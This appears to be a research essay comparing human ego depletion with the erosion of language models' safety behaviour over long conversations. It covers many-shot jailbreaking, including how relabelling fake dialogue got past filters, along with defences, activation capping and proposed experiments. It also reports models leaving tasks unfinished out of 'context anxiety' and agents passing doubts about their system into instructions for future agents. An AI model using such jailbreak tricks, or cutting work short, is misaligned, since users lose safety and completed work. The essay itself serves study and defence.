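If willpower runs on blood sugar, a sugary drink should restore it once the body has absorbed the sugar, and rinsing the mouth with the same drink should do nothing. In 2007, Gailliot and colleagues reported nine studies in which blood sugar fell after self-control, people with lower blood sugar did worse on the next task, and a sugary drink helped but a diet drink did not. Other teams later reported that rinsing was enough. Jarrett (2012), in *Labs worldwide report converging evidence that undermines the low-sugar theory*, concluded from several new studies that depleted willpower has to do with motivation and how people allocate their glucose, rather than a lack of it.

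Neither finding has held up well. Vadillo, Gold and Osman (2016) report in *The bitter truth about sugar and willpower* that a reanalysis of the 2007 data found that self-control did not lower blood sugar, and that another critic calculated that the nine studies produced more significant results than studies of their size should. *No Sugar Coating Problems for the Glucose Model*, a blog post by an opponent of the theory, describes two experiments by Lange and Eggert, with 70 and 115 people, in which glucose drinks failed to counteract depletion. *Turn It All You Want* reports another study with no effect. Vadillo and colleagues also count the experiments by Job and colleagues as a failed replication, because sugar helped only people who thought willpower was limited.

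Vadillo and colleagues then examined 38 results from 19 articles with p-curve, a method that uses only significant results. If there is no effect, significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with half below 0.025. If there is an effect, more of them should be very small. Even among studies with only 33% power, about 70% of the significant p-values should be below 0.025.

The p-values in the sugar studies were significantly flatter than this, and Vadillo and colleagues could not distinguish them from an even spread. Leaving out the rinsing studies made no difference. P-curve ignores nonsignificant results, so unpublished failures cannot distort it. But it describes the studies as a group, so it cannot show which of them are wrong or why. For now, these studies are poor evidence that swallowing sugar refills a reserve or that tasting it restores motivation.

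### Practising self-control

According to the reserve theory, practice should weaken self-control for a while but strengthen it over time, as exercise does to a muscle. Researchers typically test this by having people spend about two weeks using their weaker hand for everyday tasks, sitting up straight or doing computer exercises. They then measure self-control on something unrelated.

The estimated effect of self-control training has shrunk, as it did for ego depletion. Hagger's 2010 meta-analysis put it at 1.07, but included three studies with extremely large effects, one of them above 8. *Does self-control training improve self-control?* (Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues, 2017) combined 33 studies with 2,616 people and found an effect of 0.30 (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.42). Corrections for publication bias lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.24. *Is Practicing Self-Control the Key to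 Reducing Aggression?*, an ISRA article by the team behind another meta-analysis, reports an effect of 0.36 from 29 experiments and says that publication bias alone does not explain it.

The size of the effect in Friese and colleagues' data depended on how researchers had done the study and who they were.

| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Published: 0.37 | Unpublished: 0.13 |
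| Control group | Did nothing: 0.43 | Did another task: 0.23 |
| Researchers | Baumeister or his known collaborators: 0.51 | Others: 0.22 |
| Self-control measured | After an effortful task: 0.60 | Without one: 0.21 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. The control group matters because people who have practised something for two weeks may expect to do better and try harder. In *Does self-control improve with practice?*, Miles, Sheeran and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier studies.

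In the last row of the table, practice helped most when people had already used self-control, which seems to support the reserve theory. But the two figures differ by 0.39, while the drop that practice is supposed to prevent was 0.06 to 0.10 in the large replications with short first tasks. Practice cannot have prevented a drop of 0.39 unless the effortful tasks in the training studies were far more draining. Friese and colleagues also conclude that there is too little evidence to say that overriding habits is what makes the training work.

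### Rest

Rest is the obvious remedy for tiredness, but its success would be weak evidence about the cause, because rest could refill a reserve, clear a waste product or relieve boredom. Evidence from working life on whether breaks help is also inconsistent. Israeli parole boards made more favourable rulings after lunch, though the order of the cases may explain this, and Swedish nurses' decisions hardly changed after a break.

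A better test would compare different breaks of equal length. Suppose people sort letters for an hour, then either sit quietly or do something that demands a different kind of self-control, such as hiding their emotions during a film. If all self-control draws on one reserve, only the quiet break should help, but if particular parts of the brain tire, both should help with the letters. Another test could compare an hour's nap with an hour of quiet rest while awake. The nap should help more if Ordali's team is right that parts of the tired brain briefly behave as if asleep.

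### A fresh context

Waiting does not restore a language model's safety behaviour, because neither its weights nor the text in its context changes while a conversation sits unused overnight. The software might add the new date to the context, or the developer might replace the model, but any change in behaviour would then come from the different text or weights.

Removing examples of bad behaviour from the context takes effect at the model's next reply. In the earlier worked example of the Bayesian account, the bad character has a probability of 88% after 64 such examples, and a week's pause would not change that. Deleting 48 of them lowers the probability to 12%. In a new conversation, it returns to its starting value of 0.25%.

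Someone who has sorted letters for six hours needs time to recover, and would presumably still be tired even if she forgot everything she had done that day. A model needs no time to recover, but the earlier text must be gone from its context.

Memory features and summaries can bring back some of the earlier text. If a chatbot has gradually agreed to discuss dangerous doses of a drug, and a stored note records that it advises this user on dosing, the next conversation begins with a trace of that concession.

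Starting a new conversation can make a model less safe by removing earlier text that revealed a user's bad intent. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5, such text made the model safer. Without it, the model might again assume that the user means well. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to prevent this by carrying the warning signs into later conversations.

Removing the text is not always necessary. In the insider-trading conversation, ordinary how-to questions brought Qwen partly back to its usual behaviour while the original role-play instruction remained in the context. Lu and colleagues call the assistant character an attractor, a state the model tends to return to.

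### Warnings and examples of refusal

A developer can also leave the harmful text in place and add text to counteract it. Anthropic tested two such defences on Claude 2.0 in 2024, using 256 harmful questions and prompts with 8 to 205 examples of bad behaviour. One defence put a warning before the examples and a shorter one after the question. The other put 20 examples of the model refusing harmful requests at the start of the prompt.

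| Defence, with 205 bad examples | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 examples of refusal | 54% |
| Written warnings | 2% |

The warnings cut the odds of a harmful reply by a factor of about 75, and the refusals by a factor of only about 1.3. According to the paper's main text, these results came from requests involving deception, but the appendix describes questions from every category of harm. Both report a similar pattern with shorter prompts.

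The warnings worked while the 205 examples were still in the context, so the examples had not removed the model's ability to refuse. Similarly, the payments in Muraven and Slessareva's experiments improved self-control without giving people a rest.

The test does not show that instructions are generally stronger than examples. The second warning came right after the harmful question, while 205 bad examples stood between the refusals and the question. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples had more effect next to the final request, so distance may have weakened the refusals. The bad examples also outnumbered the refusals ten to one. A developer could add more refusals to match a longer attack, but Anthropic considers it impractical for a defence to depend on the size of the attack.

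Anthropic did not measure whether the warnings made the model refuse more harmless requests. In the first warning, it told the model that the question might be a trick but might also be harmless, presumably to avoid needless refusals. Even a small increase in such refusals could matter. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack of this kind, and the warnings make the model refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests, there would be about 17 needless refusals for every harmful reply prevented. Adding the warnings only to very long prompts would reduce the number of needless refusals, since most harmless requests are short.

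Blocking the attack before it reaches the model is difficult. A filter could look for fake conversations in a prompt, but the attack still worked when Anthropic swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes even seemed to make it more effective. A limit on prompt length would leave less room for examples, but combining the examples with another known trick made harmful replies more common at every length, so an attacker would need fewer examples.

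Reminders have helped newer models too. Repeating the rule made unapproved deletions rarer in the email experiment, and the standing instructions on claude.ai made Claude Fable 5.1 safer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Neither result shows how often a reminder needs repeating in a long conversation, or how many harmless requests reminders would lead a model to refuse.

### Activation capping

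Lu and colleagues tried to stop persona drift inside the model, using a method called activation capping. Whenever the model's position on the Assistant Axis falls below a chosen minimum, the software moves it back up to that minimum:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the minimum position.

In the earlier example with two activations, v is (0.8, 0.6), the default assistant is at position 6 and the average role is at position 1. If τ is 5, activations of (2, −1) move from position 1 to position 5 and become (5.2, 1.4). Activations of (6, 2) are already at position 6, so they stay the same, whereas ordinary steering would shift both sets of activations.

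The best results came from capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token. Capping a single layer was not enough. The minimum position the cap allowed was close to the default assistant's average, so the cap probably also adjusts many ordinary replies a little.

Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that asked the models to play harmful characters. The reduction is relative, so a model that had answered 80% of the prompts harmfully would still do so for about 32%. The models did not get worse at following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved their scores.

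Like the steering tests, this is evidence that a model's position on the axis affects its behaviour, but the remaining harmful replies suggest that its position is only part of the cause. The true benefit may be somewhat smaller than 60%, because Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and minimums and to measure the benefit.

The evidence on long conversations is weaker because Lu and colleagues replayed only a few and kept the user messages the same. A real user would have reacted to the capped models' safer replies, perhaps by calming down or pressing harder. Ding and colleagues also tried steering Qwen along the same axis after a long programming session, but this did not restore its usual manner.

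Capping could also make a model worse at things users legitimately want. A novelist who asks for a frightening villain needs the model to move away from its usual character, and none of the four ability tests measured how well a capped model can do this.

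## Whether the two share a mechanism

The theory of ego depletion predicts that a person's reserve of willpower refills during rest, but a language model's safety behaviour is the same after a week's pause in a conversation as before it. This is evidence against a shared mechanism. The theory makes other predictions, and existing experiments on models are relevant to most of them.

### A reserve inside a model

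In the formula for a reserve of willpower, R falls with effort and rises with recovery. To apply it to a model, suppose that each refusal takes some effort and that

log-odds of refusing = R − T

where T is how strongly a request pulls the model towards answering. If R starts at 5 and each refusal lowers it by 0.1, the model refuses a request with T = 2 about 95% of the time at first, but only 50% of the time after 30 refusals.

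If a model worked like this, its refusals would weaken the more it had refused, whatever the text was about. Refusing to help with fraud would make it less likely to refuse a question about weapons, because the same R applies to both. Refusing more would never make the model stricter. R would recover over time, and researchers should be able to find something inside the model that corresponds to it.

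Effort is hard to define for a model. Writing a token of a refusal takes about as much computation as writing a token of a recipe, and refusals are usually short. For models that write out their reasoning before they reply, the length of that reasoning might serve as a measure of effort. But many-shot jailbreaking weakens the safety behaviour of a model that has not yet refused anything, and the content of the examples matters as well as their number. Padding the context with random tokens can also weaken refusals, although the padding contains nothing harmful and reading it is not an act of self-control.

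Bad behaviour in models spreads from one topic to another. For example, reckless financial advice in the context led Gemini to give bad advice about loneliness. But the financial advice had far less effect when it came from documents than when it came from an assistant, and the depletion of a limited reserve would not explain that difference. The spread also fits the Bayesian account, since a reckless character would be reckless about most things.

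Long contexts do not always weaken refusals. Hadeliya and colleagues found that random padding made one model refuse less and another refuse more. Claude Opus 5 became stricter as a user's bad intent became clearer. These results do not completely rule out a limited reserve, because a larger opposite effect could hide a small drain.

If models have a reserve, harmless conversation rather than time might restore it. Practical questions did bring Qwen back towards its usual character in the conversation about insider trading. But a long session of harmless work should then have restored the models in the programming study too, and most of the 23 sounded less like their usual selves after it.

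Because the model's weights are fixed, the reserve R would have to be a number that the model computes from the text, such as a running count of its refusals. Training could in principle produce a model that does this.

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose a quantity that sounds similar, which they call the Fatigue Index. They calculate it at every token as

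0.40 × A + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

Here A is the loss of attention to the original prompt, E is how far the model's uncertainty about the next token lies outside a normal range, and D is how far its internal state has moved since the end of the prompt. Each ranges from 0 to 1. Across nine small models, the index had a correlation of 0.94 with repetitive writing and also predicted worse answers.

The index rises during a long piece of writing, as a measure of tiredness should. But when Marwah and colleagues put neutral filler in the context and kept the question the same, attention to the prompt was already near zero at the start of the reply. A reserve should still be full then, because the model has not yet done any work. The index also has no clear connection to safety. A stock refusal is predictable, so a model that refuses with near certainty could score as more fatigued than one that is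 less certain to refuse.

A model's position on the Assistant Axis is a more promising candidate, since pushing a model along the axis changes how often it gives harmful replies. But Lu and colleagues found that the position depends mostly on the user's latest message, so it does not behave like a resource that earlier replies use up.

### The refused-requests test

A researcher could look for a reserve more directly by giving a model 50 harmful requests that it refuses, followed by one on a different subject. If every refusal costs the model δ, then after n refusals the log-odds of refusing the last request are

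L₀ − δn

where L₀ is their value in a fresh conversation. If earlier replies are instead evidence about which character is speaking, each refusal points towards a character that refuses, and the log-odds are

L₀ + γ × n^(1−α)

Suppose the last request is a borderline one that the model refuses half the time in a fresh conversation, so that L₀ = 0. With δ = 0.05, the 50 refusals would lower that rate to about 8%. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, they would raise it to about 80%. If the model already represents its role as an assistant that refuses, γ could be close to zero, and the rate would stay near 50%. A plainly dangerous request would be a poor choice for this test, because a model that refuses it 99% of the time has almost no room to become stricter.

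Turning down 50 requests might tire a person in a way that reading about someone else doing so would not. A model's next reply, however, depends only on its weights and its context, so 50 refusals that a researcher pastes in have the same effect as 50 identical ones that the model wrote itself, as long as the researcher also pastes in any hidden reasoning that would have stayed in the context. Any drain would therefore have to come from having the refusals in the context rather than from the act of refusing, which already makes it very different from what the theory of willpower describes.

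Experiments that paste refusals into a model's context are also relevant. In Anthropic's 2024 test, putting 20 refusals before 205 bad examples slightly reduced Claude 2.0's harmful replies. The reduction was only about 1.6 times the standard error, so the refusals may have had no effect, but there is no sign that they weakened the model's later resistance. In the version of Milgram's experiment with 11 models, leaving a model's earlier doubts in the context seemed to make later refusals more likely.

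Salmani and Lewis come closest to running the test in a live conversation, and their models did weaken. But once a model makes a concession, the conversation is no longer a run of refusals. Salmani and Lewis suggest that even a partial refusal may encourage the model to concede more.

None of these experiments varied the number of complete refusals while keeping the length and subject of the conversation the same. A proper test would need at least four kinds of earlier conversation, all equally long. The table shows how each should affect refusals of the last request.

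| 50 earlier exchanges | If refusing drains a reserve | If earlier replies are evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, refused | Fewer refusals | As many or more |
| Harmful requests, answered | No change | Fewer refusals |
| Harmless requests, answered | No change | Little change, or more |
| Harmless requests, refused | Fewer refusals | As many or more |

The most informative comparison is between refusing harmful requests and answering them, because the two explanations predict opposite results. Answering harmless requests shows the effect of length. Fifty harmful requests also reveal that the user has bad intentions, which could make a model stricter whatever it replied. The last row avoids this problem, because a cookery chatbot told not to discuss sport could refuse 50 questions about football without learning anything bad about the user.

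Researchers would also have to deal with conversations in which the model gives in during the first 50 requests. Discarding them would leave only the conversations in which the model was firmest, so it would be better to paste in all the refusals. The same neutral text should come before the last request in every condition, because recent examples can have more influence than older ones.

Detecting a change from 50% to 45% takes about 1,570 final replies per condition, by the same formula used for experiments on people. Collecting that many would be cheap with a model, though expensive in a psychology laboratory. The replies should cover many different final requests, since 1,570 answers to one question would mostly show how the model handles that question.

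Even a clear drop in refusals would not prove that the model has a reserve that refusals deplete. Developers also train models not to refuse too much, so a model may have learned to comply more after a long run of refusals. Researchers could check for this by telling the model that all its refusals were correct, which might stop it from correcting for excessive strictness but should not restore a depleted reserve.

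### The case for a shared mechanism

A supporter of the comparison could drop the idea of a depletable reserve and still argue that people and models have something important in common. How much they have in common depends partly on whether we compare what they compute or how they compute it, a distinction the neuroscientist David Marr made in 1982. A pocket calculator and a child counting on her fingers should both get 12 for 7 plus 5, but only the child will be slower with larger numbers or lose her place if interrupted.

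One argument for a shared mechanism is that attention is limited in both people and models. A dieter at a party has to keep her diet in mind despite the food and the conversation. In a model, attention weights always add up to one, so every token that comes after an operator's instruction can take attention away from it. Inzlicht and Schmeichel think that after people use self-control, their attention shifts towards temptation. Both failures might therefore occur when a standard, such as the diet or the instruction, gets too little attention.

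Ego depletion is the effect of an earlier task on a later one, after the earlier task has ended. In the 1998 experiment, the participants who ate radishes had finished eating before they started the puzzle. In a model, earlier text competes for attention only because it is still in the context, which is more like divided attention than ego depletion.

The comparison with competing aims looks stronger, because the formulas have the same form. In the account where motivation shifts from duties to wants, a person who gives weight w to duty resists a temptation if

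log(w / (1 − w)) + log(value of the duty / value of the temptation) > 0

In the earlier example, a tiring task lowered w from 0.5 to 0.4. This reduced the left side from 0.22 to −0.18, so she gave in. For models, the Bayesian account also adds a starting preference to a pull in one direction. With the earlier invented values, the log-odds of the usual assistant after N bad examples are 6 − √N, which falls below zero once N exceeds 36.

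But almost any choice between two options fits this form, such as a shopper's choice between two coats. The similarity means little unless the same kinds of events change the balance in both cases. For people, a long stretch of harmless letter-sorting might lower w, and money might raise it again. For models, the balance depends on what the text says and where it appears. A person could become less willing to resist without learning anything new about herself, whereas in the Bayesian account every change comes from new evidence.

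Both cases can also involve a build-up. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that mental work leaves a waste product in the brain, and the text of a conversation likewise accumulates until someone clears it. In their formula, the text would correspond to waste that never clears by itself (k = 0), and a new conversation would remove all of it at once. This comparison fits restoration better than the comparison to a draining reserve. However, more waste should always make control harder, whereas more text can make a model refuse more or less, depending on its content.

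The theories of willpower closest to the Bayesian account of AI models are those in which people act on beliefs about themselves. According to Job, Dweck and Walton, people who think willpower is limited ease off when they believe they have little left. In the Bayesian account, a model similarly infers from its context what kind of assistant it is playing. Bigelow and colleagues note that Bayesian models have also successfully explained human thought. They also fitted their formula to a task without any characters, in which a model had to learn that labels such as "positive" and "negative" had been swapped, so the account is not limited to personality.

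If both accounts were right, people and models would be computing something similar. Findings about inference in one could then apply to the other. For example, vivid evidence about oneself might outweigh a larger amount of weak evidence in both. But this would not show that they share a mechanism, because two systems can approximate Bayes' rule by different procedures, just as a child and a calculator add in different ways.

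The beliefs would also differ, since a person's is about how much energy she has and a model's, if "belief" is the right word, is about who is speaking. The comparison with depletion also depends on the claim that beliefs about willpower cause it, which later replications have mostly failed to support. The foot-in-the-door effect may be a better human comparison, because people seem to draw conclusions from what they have already agreed to.

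### Acting tired

Models learned to write from human text, which has many descriptions of people running out of patience, energy and willpower. A model might behave as if it were tired because that is how people in its training data behave after a long struggle.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested eight models on a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. The model had to write "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow" at each of 20 steps, which represented minutes. They ran the test 84,540 times and sorted the reasons models gave just before eating.

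Desire or temptation was the main reason in 42.6% of cases where the model gave in early, but in only 16.0% near the end. Tiredness, boredom or accumulated effort was the main reason in 19.7% of the late cases, compared with 10.6% of all cases. Bogdanov and colleagues think this is most likely because the models have learned how people talk about self-control, not because anything was depleted. The task may also have encouraged such reasons, since a model cannot plausibly complain about a long wait at the first step.

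The models' explanations suggested depletion more than their behaviour did. About 6.2% ate the marshmallow at the first step. After that, the chance of giving in averaged less than 0.7% per step, whereas a draining reserve should make it rise. However, this average combines very different models, and the least patient ones drop out early. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral had a second wave of giving in late in the test, and they also cited tiredness more often. Either depletion or imitation of depletion could explain that pattern.

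Telling a model that it was a child rather than an adult also multiplied its odds of eating at each step by 8.65. The "child" had not waited longer or worked harder than the "adult", so a few words in the instructions were enough to change the model's apparent self-control.

Andrew Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen came a little closer to a two-task experiment. According to ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why*, they had agents running on models such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT summarise repetitive documents. Imas reports in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* that grinding work sometimes made agents more likely to doubt the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The agents also passed these attitudes on in instructions they wrote for future agents. The essay suggests that the agents were acting out views about work learned from human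 text.

This result may not apply to most models. According to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026), some of the differences appeared in only one of the three models, and how the researchers treated or paid the agents made little difference. The researchers also measured opinions, not self-control. Nobody seems to have published a standard two-task experiment on language models, in which some runs start with a demanding task and others with an easy one, and all then take the same unrelated test of self-control.

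Programmers have reported a behaviour that looks even more like a person trying to save energy. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), from Cognition, the company that makes the programming agent Devin, describes "context anxiety" in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. When the model seemed to expect its context window to run out, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained.

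Cognition found that instructions at the start of the prompt were not enough to stop this, and had to repeat them at the end. The model also behaved normally when the company switched on a context window of a million tokens but kept the actual limit at 200,000.

This is similar to Baumeister's later theory, in which people should respond to how much willpower they think they have left. A false impression of having more room was enough to help the model. In the sugar experiments by Job and colleagues, however, people who only believed they had consumed sugar benefited less than those who had consumed it.

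A model can also wrongly conclude that it has too few tokens left because it overestimates how many a problem needs. *Lost in Context* (2026) found that models showing context anxiety overestimated the tokens needed by about 24%, while models that attempted problems without it underestimated by 19%. If a problem needs 100,000 tokens and the model has 110,000 left, an estimate of 124,000 would make the problem look impossible, while an estimate of 81,000 would make it look easy. The paper treats the overestimates as the cause of the anxiety, but a model that says a problem is too long is likely to give a high estimate anyway, so the overestimates and the anxiety may partly be measures of the same thing.

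Finishing tasks too early seems to be specific to particular models rather than a basic limit of language models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* confirms that Sonnet 4.5 did this and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not, with the same surrounding software. Summarising Sonnet's context had not solved the problem, so Anthropic had to clear the context completely.

Some newer models also save space when they do not need to. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) measured how full the context was when models first chose to summarise it. When told to consider summarising only at 85% of the limit, Kimi first did so at about 84%. Without that instruction, Kimi first did so at 29% and Anthropic's Opus at 16%. The paper suggests that models summarise early because developers train many of them to keep their contexts short. Saving space can still be sensible, since it let Kimi K3 process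 41% fewer tokens in one test.

Context anxiety involves a resource that really can run out, but it makes the model's work less thorough rather than making the model less likely to refuse. It could still matter for safety if an agent rushed and skipped a check or failed to ask for permission.

Researchers could distinguish imitation from a real decline by varying the signs of tiredness separately from the amount of work. They could tell a model after two messages that it has been working for ten hours, or give it ten hours of work with no mention of time. Its safety behaviour should weaken in the first case if it is imitating tired people, and in the second if it has a reserve that work depletes. A model that copies what people wrote about willpower should also show the large effect that psychologists reported for years, even if real people hardly show it after short tasks.

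If models do imitate tiredness, human behaviour helped to cause their resemblance to people. But a model can act tired without the process that makes people tired, just as a sober actor can play a drunk convincingly.

### Comparing the evidence

There are far more studies of people than of models, but the best studies of people find almost no effect after short tasks, while the few studies of models find large effects. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the share of safe replies fell on average from 96% to about 30%. Multiplying the change in log-odds by √3/π, a standard conversion, gives an effect size of about 2.2, compared with 0.06 in the 2021 test of ego depletion by Vohs and colleagues.

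These figures are not directly comparable. People differ in ability, mood and interest, while copies of one model differ only by chance and by the conversation they have had, so the same absolute change produces a larger effect size in the model.

Salmani and Lewis used only two requests, so the large number of conversations also makes the model results look more general than they are. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.1, then by the formula for correlated trials, 2,500 conversations about that request give about as much information as ten conversations about different requests.

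Automatic judges are another weakness, although mistakes made at a steady rate would not create a decline. Lu and colleagues compared their judge with a human on 200 replies and found 91.6% agreement. Suppose a judge is right 91.6% of the time for safe and unsafe replies alike. A true fall from 96% to 30% would then appear as a slightly smaller one, from about 88% to 33%. A judge could produce a false decline only by becoming stricter as conversations got longer. Salmani and Lewis have left checks by other judges and by people for future work.

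The model studies also conflict on whether length or content matters more, and whether padding strengthens or weakens refusals. Some of this may reflect real differences between models. But the literature on ego depletion was large and seemed consistent until many laboratories ran the same preregistered experiment, and research on long contexts has not yet had a comparable test. Such a test should be easier to arrange for models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat an experiment on the same weights.

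Researchers have not agreed on what mechanism would explain willpower depletion in people, or even on whether a few minutes of self-control cause any decline. Better experiments on models might therefore not settle whether the two share a mechanism.
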